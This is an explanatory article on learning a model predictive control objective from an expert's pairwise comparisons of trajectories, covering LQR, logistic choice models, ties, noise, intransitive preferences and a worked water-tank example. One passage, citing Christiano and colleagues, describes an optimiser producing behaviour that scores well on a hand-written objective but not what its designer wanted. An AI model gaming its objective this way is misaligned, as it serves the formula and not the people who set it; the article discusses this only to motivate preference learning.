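# Learning a control objective from pairwise comparisons of whole trajectories

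## Controlled systems, their costs and comparisons between runs

Learning a control objective from pairwise comparisons is a way to design an automatic controller when nobody can write down exactly what it should achieve. An expert compares recordings of the system two at a time and says which went better. An algorithm fits a function to these answers, and the controller minimises that function. Engineers have tried this on simulated chemical reactors, cars and chains of masses and springs, and a similar method trains language models to give answers that people like.

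### States, inputs and trajectories

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, in enough detail to predict what a given input will do to it. The input is whatever the controller can set. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, work with three objects in a row with springs between them. The state holds six numbers, a position and a velocity for each object, and the input holds two, the forces on the outermost objects. Time advances in steps, and the next state follows from the present state and input:

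x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The function f is the system's dynamics. Most systems also have constraints, which are limits on their states or inputs. In the spring example, neither force may exceed 1 in either direction, and the aim is to bring all three objects to rest at their zero positions.

A controller is a rule that picks the input from the current state. When it runs on the system, each input changes the state, and the new state determines the next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. A trajectory T, or run, is the finite sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, x_N and inputs u₀, …, u_(N−1) that the closed loop goes through. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, point out that one can judge a closed loop from its trajectories alone, without knowing f or even the formula inside the controller. A person who compares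 two recorded runs judges them in this way.

### The quadratic cost and the linear quadratic regulator

To find good inputs by calculation, a controller needs a cost, a number that is small when things go well. The classical choice adds up squares:

J(T) = Σ ( x_k′ Q x_k + u_k′ R u_k ), with k running from 0 to N−1

Here Q and R are matrices (tables) of weights, and the prime turns a column of numbers into a row. If all the off-diagonal entries of Q and R are zero, the formula is a weighted sum of the squared state variables and squared inputs. Q penalizes being away from the target, and R penalizes effort. Lall notes in *Linear quadratic regulator* that keeping both small usually involves a conflict, because a large input can drive the state to zero fast.

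When the dynamics are linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), and there are no constraints, this problem has an exact solution, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It is the rule u = −Kx that minimises the quadratic cost. Solving a standard matrix equation gives the gain matrix K from A, B, Q and R.

Suppose a pump adds or removes an amount u of water from a tank at each step, so that the level x, measured from the target, follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). With Q and R both equal to 1 and a run of unlimited length, the LQR rule is u = −0.62x, and less than 1% of the initial deviation remains after five steps. Raising R to 10 changes the rule to u = −0.27x, which leaves 21% after five steps, while lowering R to 0.1 changes it to u = −0.92x. Multiplying Q and R by the same positive factor leaves the rule unchanged, because the same inputs minimise both costs.

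### Model predictive control

LQR takes no account of constraints: if the rule demands more than the pump can deliver, the calculation no longer holds. Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits by solving a fresh optimisation problem at every step:

1. Measure the current state x(t).
2. Using f, predict the trajectories that could follow over the next N steps, the horizon, and find the one with the lowest cost among those that respect the constraints.
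3. Apply the first input of that trajectory and discard the rest.
4. At the next step, measure the new state and begin again.

The plan is the trajectory found in the second step, and the run is what the system actually does. They can differ even when f is perfectly accurate. In the tank, with both weights at 1, a horizon of two steps and a deviation of 1, the lowest-cost plan removes half the deviation with the first input and leaves the second input at zero, because the cost doesn't include the level after the second input. The planned levels are 1, 0.5, 0.5. But the controller replans after each step and removes half of the remaining deviation each time, so the levels in the run are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125.

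With a one-step horizon, the controller never acts, because the cost counts only the effort and the present level, which no input can alter. With a three-step horizon, it removes 60% of the level at each step, and longer horizons approach the 62% that LQR removes. Engineers often add a cost term for the last predicted state, partly to compensate for a short horizon.

### Why the cost is hard to write

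The tank has only one state, one input and known dynamics, yet changing the horizon while keeping Q and R fixed can make an idle controller act quickly. Real problems have many more parameters to set. For the three objects on springs, Q and R together have 24 independent entries. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), in *Preference-based MPC calibration*, list what an engineer must choose for a typical MPC controller: the prediction horizon, the horizon over which the input may vary, weights on the tracking error, on the input and on changes in the input, a penalty for exceeding soft limits, and the tolerances of the numerical solver. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, write that there is often "no immediate relation" between the parameters of the cost function and the closed-loop behaviour they produce, so the engineer adjusts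 the parameters, runs the system, looks at the result and adjusts them again.

Software can take over that search if someone supplies a figure of merit for the finished run. However, Zhu and colleagues observe that performance in practice depends on several criteria at once, and that the people who tune controllers find it difficult to combine them in one formula. *C-GLISp* (2021) gives the example of a car that has to stay in its lane and get round obstacles smoothly and safely, where no single index fixed in advance captures good driving. Stenger and colleagues give comfort as another example. They add that an engineer who tries to write a cost function for it may need several rounds of optimisation to get it right, in which case the effort has only moved from tuning the controller to tuning the objective.

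A wrong formula can also do harm, because the optimiser will follow it as written. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It argues that a simple hand-written objective for such a task will often produce behaviour that scores well on the formula but is not what the person who wrote it wanted.

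### Comparing, scoring and demonstrating

An expert who can recognize a good run can also convey that knowledge by scoring each run, demonstrating a good one, or comparing runs in pairs.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that people made fewer errors when comparing two items directly than when giving numerical answers. Numbers look more informative because they can always be turned into an ordering, while an ordering can't be turned back into numbers. The researchers ran seven online experiments with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person either to give numerical answers or to choose the larger of two items. The tasks included judging the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. After the researchers converted the numbers into orderings, direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks,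 from 29% against 31% for rating advertising taglines to 17% against 46% for distances between cities. People evidently do not compare items by estimating a number for each and then subtracting. Direct comparison was also faster in every task, though some of the time saved may come simply from one choice covering two items.

Each comparison, however, yields only a single bit. Shah and colleagues also worked out how well the underlying values can be recovered from either kind of data. Comparisons give the better estimate only when their error per answer is low enough to make up for how little information each one carries.

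Experts show the same pattern as crowds. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each specialist rated the paintings in one category from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the rankings from comparisons reached 0.795 and those from ratings 0.697, and the advantage held when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. But the comparisons gave only an order in arbitrary units, so they didn't show whether the best painting was excellent or merely better than the others. This matters much less for a controller, which has to find the plan with the lowest score. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which plan that is.

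Runs of a machine differ from circles and paintings, and for runs the evidence that comparisons are easier than scores is weaker than people suggest when they cite it. Christiano and colleagues, who worked with video games and simulated robots, report that comparisons were easier in some of their domains. Stenger and colleagues say only that they expect rating on a numerical scale to be much harder, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) likewise attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier. The assumption is plausible, because an expert who scores runs has to keep the scale consistent over a whole session, which comparisons don't require.

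Demonstration fails for a different reason. People can often recognise behaviour they want but cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues note that it is hard to show a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape how to move. Demonstrating is also among the more demanding kinds of feedback to give, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Zhu and colleagues are mainly concerned that a method that learns from an expert's demonstrations cannot improve on them.

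Even an expert who can perform a task well may not demonstrate how they want a controller to perform it. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, recorded 15 people in a driving simulator. At a later session, the same people rode as passengers through four tasks in each of four styles, which were aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own, without knowing that the last was theirs. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and on average the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. People tended to prefer the style they believed was theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but that belief was only loosely related to how they had actually driven (0.40). A controller trained on their driving would therefore have learned a different style from the one they preferred.

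Basu and colleagues' sample was small and young, and their simulator gave no sensation of motion, but a later simulator study had a similar result. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some subjects preferred a car that drove as they did, and most favoured a passive style that adapted to traffic. Basu and colleagues collected preferences as ratings on a seven-point scale, so their result is evidence against learning from demonstrations but doesn't show whether comparisons work better than ratings.

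### From scores to choices

To learn from comparisons one needs a link between a hidden number and a visible choice. Suppose that each trajectory T has a score σ(T), with lower scores for better runs. The simplest link would have the expert always pick the lower score, but real people waver when two runs are close, and sometimes slip. The logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, therefore predicts a probability. In the form that El Hasnaouy and colleagues use,

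P(expert prefers T₁ to T₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ(T₁) − σ(T₂)))

If the first run scores 3 and the second scores 5, the difference is −2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, the model gives a probability of 1/1.135, or 0.88, that the expert prefers the first run. Equal scores give 0.5, and a second run that scores 6 more than the first gives 0.998. Plotted against the gap in scores, the probability follows an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

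The formula uses only the gap between scores, so runs that score 13 and 15 also give 0.88. The size of the gap affects this probability, though not which plan has the lowest cost. Doubling every score changes the first pair to 6 and 10 and raises the probability to 0.98, so the order is unchanged but the model now describes a more consistent expert. Fitting the model means looking for scores that make the expert's actual choices probable.

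### What should the number describe?

The formula works for anything that can have a score, and researchers disagree about whether to score the whole trajectory, the controller's settings, or each single step. Krupa and colleagues learn a score for the whole trajectory and use it as the cost that MPC minimises. Zhu and colleagues keep the usual form of the MPC cost and learn a score for the controller's settings, written ξ here, to find the weights and horizons whose runs the expert likes best. Christiano and colleagues learn a reward for each step and explain the expert's choice between short clips by the sum of the rewards in each clip. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) still describes this approach as common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward.

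A controller minimises a score and maximises a reward, so replacing scores with rewards in the logistic formula reverses the sign of the difference in the exponent. Throughout, σ stands for the trajectory score and θ for its adjustable parameters. The original papers use these letters differently. Christiano and colleagues write σ for the clip itself, Zhu and colleagues write σ for a small tolerance and θ for the controller's settings, and Shah and colleagues write σ for the amount of noise in people's answers.

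## The comparison data and the unknown preference function

The learned number comes from a list of pairs that records which item in each pair the expert preferred, whether the number describes a trajectory, a controller's settings or a single step.

### Runs, pairs and labels

Krupa and colleagues begin with a stock of trajectories. For their first test they simulated 50 runs of the three objects on springs, each from a random starting state and each under an LQR controller with randomly drawn weights, so the stock held both good and bad control. They then drew pairs from the stock at random and attached one label to each pair. The dataset is a list of triples:

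D = { (T_i, T_j, p) }, where p = 1 if the expert prefers T_i to T_j, and p = 0 otherwise

A label records only which of two runs was preferred, not how much better it was or in what respect. But an engineer can collect many labels from a few experiments on a real machine, since 50 runs form 1,225 different pairs.

Krupa and colleagues assume that the labels come from a preference function Π, which takes two trajectories and returns 1 if the expert prefers the first and 0 otherwise. Each label is therefore p = Π(T_i, T_j). They treat Π as unknown but accessible, meaning that nobody can write down its formula, but anyone can find its value for a pair of trajectories by showing the pair to the expert. They add that the expert may use Π "consciously or unconsciously". In their tests, they used a formula in place of the expert.

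An unknown preference function allows for an expert who can't explain their choices, but it assumes that the expert has an answer for every pair, including pairs nobody has shown them yet, and would give the same answer if a pair came up again. It also assumes that the answer depends only on the two recordings, and not on things like fatigue or the layout of the screen. Suppose an expert always picks the run on the left. Shown A beside B, then B beside C, then C beside A, this expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking fits those answers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of 20 AI models, found that models acting as judges were more likely to give circular answers like these if they strongly favoured one position. Showing some pairs twice, with the sides swapped, reveals this bias.

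An expert may also judge a recording by what they think would have happened after it ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people who judge a fragment by the rewards collected in it plus the value of its final state. For example, an expert may mark down a run that ends with the objects near their targets but moving fast. The label then depends partly on the expert's belief about how the system would continue, which may be wrong.

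The definition of Π does not require the answers to be consistent with a single ranking of the runs. Comparing every pair of 50 runs gives 1,225 answers, which can form 2^1225 patterns, but only about 2^214 of these patterns match a ranking. Assuming that one score explains every answer is therefore a strong restriction.

### Which pairs are informative

Krupa and colleagues paired runs regardless of where they started. In a later paper, the same four researchers (El Hasnaouy and colleagues) admit a pair only if both runs start from the same state, because they argue that other comparisons are not meaningful. Their example compares the best possible run from a state away from the target with a run that stays at the target throughout with no input. The expert would choose the motionless run, but that choice doesn't show how good the other run is compared with runs from its own starting state.

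The water tank is a less extreme example. With Q and R equal to 1, the optimal controller has a total cost of about 1.62 when it starts from a deviation of 1. A controller that does nothing for ten steps has a total cost of only 0.1 when it starts from a deviation of 0.1. The second run is far better by the quadratic cost, although nobody would want its controller.

Another reason to pair trajectories with a common start is that MPC compares only plans that begin at the present state. A term c(x₀) in σ that depends only on the starting state therefore does not affect its choice. This term also cancels from σ(T₁) − σ(T₂) when the two trajectories share a start, so the label provides information only about differences that the controller will use. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang et al., 2024) relies on the same cancellation when training a language model on pairs of answers to a single prompt.

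Krupa and colleagues' results suggest that the starting state can decide many of the labels. Before any learning, quadratic costs with random weights predicted 82.6% of the unseen labels in one test and 83.2% in the other. This is probably because many pairs compared a trajectory from an easy starting state with one from a hard starting state, so almost any sensible cost ranked them correctly. Krupa and colleagues did not repeat the measurement on pairs with the same starting state, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

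Comparing runs with different starts can still be informative, so "not meaningful" is too strong. Suppose that the tank's cost has Q = 1 and an unknown R, and is summed over two steps. Run A starts at 1 and goes straight to the target, which costs 1 + R. Run B starts at 1.2 and stays there, which costs 2.88. If an expert prefers A, then 1 + R is less than 2.88, so R is below 1.88. This inference holds only if the expert judges each run by its total cost alone. An expert who makes allowances for the starting point may prefer A even when R is above 1.88, because A did well from where it started. If both runs have the same start, we don't need to know which way the expert judges them.

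In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) had already defined a query as a pair of short runs from the same state. Their work on a simulated bicycle shows that the choice of state also matters. From most states the bicycle falls whatever the controller does, so good and bad controllers produce nearly the same recording. They therefore started the runs close to balance, where poor control was easy to recognise.

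They also warn that experts find similar runs hard to compare and make more errors on them. El Hasnaouy and colleagues found that similar runs also cause a problem for the algorithm. Two nearly identical runs have nearly equal scores, so a program that looks for pairs whose ranking is uncertain will keep selecting runs that barely differ. Their program therefore also takes into account how far apart the two runs are.

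### Ties

Sometimes the expert sees no meaningful difference between two trajectories. If the only labels are 1 and 0, Π(A, B) = 0 could mean that B is better or that the two are tied. Asking about the pair again in reverse order would distinguish these cases, since a tie gives 0 both times, but the usual dataset has only one label per pair.

Krupa and colleagues' second rule shows how much tied pairs can affect the result. It ranks the run with the shorter settling time higher, where settling time is the number of steps after which the objects stay within a small band around their targets. If the settling times are equal, it ranks the run with the smaller peak force higher. The researchers also tried the rule without this tie-break and removed all pairs with equal settling times. With 1,000 labels and no limit on the force, the controller trained with the tie-break settled in a median of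 8 steps with an average peak force of 2.38. The one trained without it settled in a median of 5 steps, but its average peak force was 6.38. The two rules differ only in how they treat pairs with equal settling times, so all the information about force came from those pairs.

Instead of removing ties, one can give them a probability of their own. Davidson proposed a model of this kind in 1970, and Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, recover it as a special case of theirs. Let g = σ(T₂) − σ(T₁) be the gap in favour of the first run, and let ν be a positive number that is larger for experts who declare ties readily. The three answers then have probabilities in the proportions

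first run : second run : tie = exp(g/2) : exp(−g/2) : ν

With ν = 1 and a gap of 2, the expert prefers the first run with probability 0.67 and the second with probability 0.09, and declares a tie with probability 0.24. Excluding ties, the expert prefers the first run 88% of the time, exactly as in the logistic model.

### Mistaken and wavering answers

If Π always returns the same answer for a given pair, a fitted score should reproduce every label. Most methods allow for errors, but they make different assumptions about which errors are likely. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the logistic curve as one of several ways to relate the gap between two trajectories' scores to the probability of preferring the higher-scoring one. Its analysis uses a linear relationship, so the probability rises in proportion to the gap until it reaches 1.

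Wilson and colleagues use a Gaussian model. They score a run by its average distance from the runs that the expert's ideal controller would produce from the same start. The expert compares the two scores with random noise added from a bell curve of spread s. For a gap g, the chance of preferring the first run is Φ(g/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. With s = 1.7 and a gap of 2, this is 0.88, the same as in the logistic model, but the two models differ at large gaps. At a gap of 6, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 400 under the logistic model and about 1 in 5,000 under the Gaussian model. A careless click on an easy pair therefore distorts a Gaussian fit more than a logistic one.

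Zhu and colleagues' method fits scores without using probabilities. The preferred option should score lower than the other by at least a small tolerance, and two options count as tied if their scores lie within that tolerance. Each comparison has a slack variable, a non-negative amount by which the scores may miss the condition. Fitting keeps the total slack small, so a label that contradicts the others adds to the total but doesn't make the problem unsolvable.

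All these models assume that errors are independent between questions, so the errors average out over repeated questions. An expert who makes the same mistake every time, for instance by overlooking a vibration too fast to see in a plot, violates this assumption. More labels from that expert reduce the uncertainty in the fitted score without correcting the mistake.

### When one score can represent all the answers

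Set noise aside and suppose that the expert has answered every question about a finite stock of runs, in both orders. Call A at least as good as B if the expert does not pick B over A, that is, if Π(B, A) = 0. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the classical result: on a finite set, a score that reproduces the answers exists if and only if the relation is a complete preference relation. This comes down to two conditions:

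- Completeness: of any two runs, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so answers that come from a score must be too. Conversely, let each run's score be the number of runs that the expert strictly prefers to it. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity every run strictly preferred to A is also strictly preferred to B, so A's score is no higher than B's. If A is strictly better, then B's score also counts A itself, while A's score does not, so A's score is strictly lower. By completeness, these cases cover every pair.

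The proof fails when there are infinitely many runs, as there are for any system whose states are real numbers, because the count may be infinite. Debreu proved in the 1950s that a continuous score still exists if preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, where continuity means roughly that a tiny change to a run can't reverse a clear preference. Without some such condition, a score may not exist. Suppose an expert puts settling time first, measures it to any precision, and considers peak force only when two settling times are exactly equal. Each possible settling time would then need its own interval of scores for the different forces, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more possible settling times than fractions, so no score can represent these preferences.

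Krupa and colleagues' settling-time rule can be written as a score because it counts settling time in whole steps. If k is the number of steps and m the peak force, the score k + m/(1 + m) reproduces the rule exactly. The second term is always below 1, so it can break ties between equal settling times but can't outweigh a whole step. This score jumps whenever k changes, which a smooth quadratic cost can't do. So an expert's preferences can have a score that is outside the family an engineer has chosen to fit.

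When disturbances are random, the same controller can produce different runs, so the expert has to rank probability distributions over runs. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that complete and transitive preferences over such distributions don't guarantee that a best controller exists. A best controller does exist if the preferences are also consistent under mixing, which implies that replacing each part of a random mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse.

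### The case against any single score

A method that fits a score to comparisons assumes that preferences are transitive. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) argue that this assumption contradicts psychological findings about how people decide. They add that even if each person's preferences are transitive, the pooled judgements of many people are unlikely to be.

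Cycles can arise without any carelessness. Consider three runs judged by three criteria, with lower figures better on each:

| Run | Settling time (steps) | Peak force | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.8 | 5% |
| B | 8 | 0.4 | 8% |
| C | 10 | 0.6 | 2% |

Suppose the expert prefers whichever run is better on more criteria. A beats B on settling time and overshoot, B beats C on settling time and force, and C beats A on force and overshoot. A score that matches these preferences would have to satisfy σ(A) < σ(B) < σ(C) < σ(A), which is impossible.

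The same table describes three experts who each vote according to one criterion. Each expert's ranking is consistent, but every comparison is decided two votes to one and the majority preferences form a cycle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives this pattern as its example of how combining several raters can produce cycles. A fitted score can also fail with only two groups. Swamy and colleagues describe a population split evenly between two options. A small error in the fitted score puts one option slightly ahead, so the optimiser chooses it almost always and leaves half of the people dissatisfied.

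They propose replacing the best-scoring option with the minimax winner, an idea from voting theory. For two options X and Y, let m(X, Y) be the chance that a judge prefers X to Y minus the chance of the reverse. Suppose two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and the first player's payoff is m(X, Y), where X is the first player's choice and Y is the second's. The minimax winner is the choice of probabilities that gives the first player the best result against the most damaging reply. In the example, it chooses A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, so against any one of them it wins, loses and ties with equal probability. If the groups behind a cycle differ in size, the probabilities shift accordingly. A minimax winner always exists, and if the preferences come from a score, it is the best option under that score.

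To find the minimax winner, Swamy and colleagues train a controller on comparisons between its own runs. A preference function compares each new run with the controller's recent ones, and the share of wins becomes the reward. In an artificial problem with three options and built-in cycles, their method came very close to the exact minimax winner, while a learned reward model typically settled on a single option. They also tried a simulated four-legged robot on a plane, with a rule under which each final position lost to those slightly further round a circle. As training went on, the robot's final position kept moving round the full circle. They expected this behaviour on average, although they could not compute the exact winner for comparison.

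The researchers built the cycles into these tests themselves, so the experiments show how the methods behave when cycles exist but not whether experts produce them. The results without cycles were mixed. When labels came from a true reward, self-play learned at least as fast as the reward model. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, self-play kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, because a fitted reward averages out errors and self-play has nothing that does so. In another test, the rule limited the reward collected in the last quarter of a run, and the reward model struggled. That model summed rewards over steps, and a score for the whole trajectory could easily express the rule, so the test is evidence against additive scores but not against single scores in general.

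The minimax winner can also require a machine to choose its style of control at random. An engineer may accept a chatbot that gives different answers on different days, but random choice is harder to justify for a reactor, particularly if one expert is responsible for it.

### One expert and one task

One could reply to Swamy and colleagues that most controllers are built for one task from one expert's comparisons, and that an apparent cycle in those comparisons is usually a mistake on two trajectories of similar quality. Their position allows for this, since their stronger argument concerns the preferences of populations.

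There is some evidence that individual people's preferences are rarely cyclic. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) asked 76 people to choose between pairs of budgets divided three ways, and 69 of them gave no cyclic answers within any group of related choices. One participant who did preferred 25–50–25 to 42–32–26, 42–32–26 to 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 to 25–50–25. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person who compares each pair of three options at random avoids a cycle three times out of four. The result also may not carry over to trajectories, because an expert who watches a machine may have more criteria to balance, and those criteria have no common unit.

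In the same study, another kind of inconsistency was much more common. Only 26 of the 76 kept the same order across three transformed versions of the options. In control, an expert might similarly prefer fast control when the deviation is large and gentle control when it is small. A general trajectory score can represent this preference because it can depend on where the run starts. A quadratic cost can't represent it, because shrinking two runs by the same factor multiplies both of their costs by the square of that factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

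If cycles are rare, ignoring them does little harm. In a perfect three-run cycle, any set of unequal scores matches at most two of the three answers, and the logistic fit to a balanced cycle gives all three runs the same score. The controller then treats the three runs as equally good but can still distinguish them from worse ones. A single score is therefore a reasonable starting point for one expert but a poor one for a committee.

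### When the expert cannot choose

Drago and colleagues drop completeness instead of transitivity. They let the expert answer that the first run is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or they are incomparable. For example, one drive may be faster and the other safer, with neither better overall. Researchers usually discard such a pair as a failure to answer, but Drago and colleagues argue that it is informative because it shows where the objectives conflict.

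When an expert can't choose between two trajectories, recording a tie would be a mistake. Suppose the expert can't choose between a fast, rough run and a slow, gentle one, and still can't choose after the fast run becomes slightly faster. If both answers count as ties, both versions of the fast run must have the same score as the slow run, and therefore the same score as each other. But the expert clearly prefers the faster version.

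Their model gives each run one number per objective, with higher numbers better. For d objectives, let δ be the list of differences between the two runs. Each answer has a strength, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that strength:

- first run better: half the sum of the entries of δ
- second run better: minus half that sum
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d times the standard deviation of the entries of δ, plus a constant β

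The standard deviation is large when one run is better on one objective and worse on another. With two objectives and α = 1, β = 0, γ = 1, the expert chooses a run that is 3 better on both objectives with probability 0.84. If the run is 3 better on one and 3 worse on the other, the expert declares the runs incomparable with probability 0.94.

The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex fitting problem, so a standard algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one. With two objectives, ideal data determine both, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. The sum of the objectives can always be recovered, so an engineer who needs one number for MPC can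 use that, although the expert's answers alone do not justify giving the objectives equal weight. The support for the model so far is mathematical, with an illustration in a small simulated grid world.

### How to tell a cycle from noise

A cycle in a dataset can arise by chance. If an expert is indifferent between three runs and answers at random, a quarter of such triples will be cyclic. To show that cycles are systematic, a researcher has to ask about the same pairs repeatedly and count how often each run in a pair wins.

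If a single score and independent noise lie behind the answers, those frequencies follow a pattern called strong stochastic transitivity. When A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, because the score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this pattern in every combination of language model and dataset it tested. It concludes that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise explains the answers. This is strong evidence about language models as judges and a reason for caution when using one in place of an expert, but the result can't be assumed to hold for people without a separate test.

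Comparison data can violate the single-score model without containing a cycle. Suppose that A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. In the logistic model, these figures correspond to gaps of 2, 2 and 1, whereas a single score would require the last gap to be 4. But A is still best and C is still worst. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) separates comparison data into a linear part, which a score explains, and a cyclic part, which it can't. In the example, the linear part has gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and the cyclic part adds 1 to each of the first two and subtracts 1 from the last. C would beat A more often than not only if the cyclic part were larger than 2. So a test can reject the single-score model even when the model ranks the runs correctly. The controller may then still choose well among the runs, although the predicted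 probabilities are wrong.

The decisive experiment for controllers would have one expert compare every pair from a set of runs with a common start. The expert would judge each pair many times, on different days and with the sides swapped, and the cycle would have to run in the same direction each time. If several experts took part, testing each separately would show whether the cycles came from individuals or only from pooling their answers. Krupa and colleagues' data could not have contained a cycle, because both of their simulated rules have a score, and El Hasnaouy and colleagues reused the settling-time rule. A strong cycle would show up after a few repetitions, but a weak one would take many more, since it takes about a hundred answers on a single pair to tell a 60% preference from an even split.

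## Learning a score for the whole trajectory

If an expert's answers are based on a single score, the next task is to find a function that approximates it closely enough for a controller to minimise. Krupa and colleagues treat this as a kind of classification problem that standard machine-learning software solves in a second or two.

### Fitting the score

The engineer first chooses a family of trajectory scores σ(T; θ), from which the parameters θ select one. For a pair (T_i, T_j), the logistic choice model turns the difference σ(T_i; θ) − σ(T_j; θ) into a probability p̂ that the expert prefers T_i. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this prediction fits the label p:

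L(p, p̂) = −p log p̂ − (1 − p) log(1 − p̂)

Since p is 1 or 0, only one of the two terms counts. When the expert did prefer T_i, the loss is 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99, 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 4.6 for a prediction of 0.01, so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. The fitted parameters θ* minimise the average loss over the n labelled pairs plus a penalty:

ρ‖θ‖² + (1/n) Σ L(p_ℓ, p̂_ℓ), with ℓ running from 1 to n

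Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters, and Krupa and colleagues set ρ to one millionth. Even this small penalty keeps the scores from growing without limit. If some θ ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all the scores moves every prediction closer to its label and lowers the loss, and without the penalty this could be repeated forever. The scale at which the scores settle matters little for control, because multiplying a score by a positive number doesn't change which plan it selects.

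The program searches for θ* in two stages. It first takes 200 steps from a random starting point with Adam, a method that follows the slope of the loss and adapts the step length for each parameter. L-BFGS-B then refines the result in up to 1,000 iterations, using recent slopes to estimate the curvature of the loss. It can also keep chosen parameters above a lower bound. On a laptop, the two stages took a total of 1.1 seconds for 20 pairs and 1.9 seconds for 1,000.

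MPC then runs as usual with σ(T; θ*) as its cost. Under the fitted model, the expert would prefer no other feasible plan to the one MPC finds. Krupa and colleagues hope the real expert would agree if the data are rich enough and the fit succeeds.

### One comparison in the water tank

We can do all of this by hand for the tank from the first section, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). Two controllers each start from a deviation of 1 and run for three steps. The slow one removes half of the deviation at each step (u = −0.5x), and the fast one removes 90% (u = −0.9x).

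| Run | Levels | Sum of squared levels | Sum of squared inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.3125 | 0.3281 |
| Fast | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 1.0101 | 0.8182 |

Let the score be q times the first sum plus r times the second, so θ consists of q and r. When q and r are both 1, the slow run scores 1.64 and the fast run 1.83, and the model gives a probability of 0.547 that the expert prefers the slow run.

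Suppose the expert prefers the fast one. The weights agree with this answer only if

1.0101q + 0.8182r < 1.3125q + 0.3281r

which means that q/r must exceed about 1.62. Fitting moves the weights in this direction. At q = r = 1 the loss is 0.79, and it falls if q rises or r falls. One step of length 1 down the slope, ignoring the small penalty, gives q = 1.17 and r = 0.73, a ratio of 1.59. A second step gives q = 1.32 and r = 0.49, a ratio of 2.7, and the model now ranks the pair as the expert did.

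The answer also changes the controller. MPC with a three-step horizon removes 60% of the level at each step when q/r is 1 and 69% when q/r is 1.62, so the expert's choice implies a controller that removes more than 69%. If the expert then prefers a run that removes 70% at each step to the fast run, that implies a q/r below 3.18 and a controller that removes less than 80%. If both answers are right, the controller should remove between 69% and 80% per step. Most of that range appears in none of the three recordings, so a fitted score can lead to a controller that nobody has tried.

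### Why a classifier of pairs is not enough

The standard way to learn from labelled pairs is to train a classifier that takes both trajectories and returns the probability that the expert prefers the first. It could be a neural network with any architecture. Krupa and colleagues reject this approach because MPC has to search over single trajectories, and such a classifier can't assign a value to one trajectory on its own.

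A free-form classifier can rank two plans differently against different references, so a controller that looks for the plan most likely to beat a fixed reference trajectory would depend on which reference was chosen. Looking instead for a plan that beats every other plan means comparing each candidate with all the others at every time step, and such a plan may not exist, because the classifier can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. It may even give A a 60% chance against B, then give B a 60% chance against A when the order of the inputs is swapped.

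Using a difference of scores prevents these problems. Exchanging the trajectories reverses the sign of the difference, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The predicted preferences follow the order of the scores, so they can't form a cycle. The plan with the lowest score has at least an even chance of being preferred to any other plan, so we can search over single trajectories instead of pairs. However, this approach assumes that one ranking explains the expert's answers, an assumption that the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues avoids.

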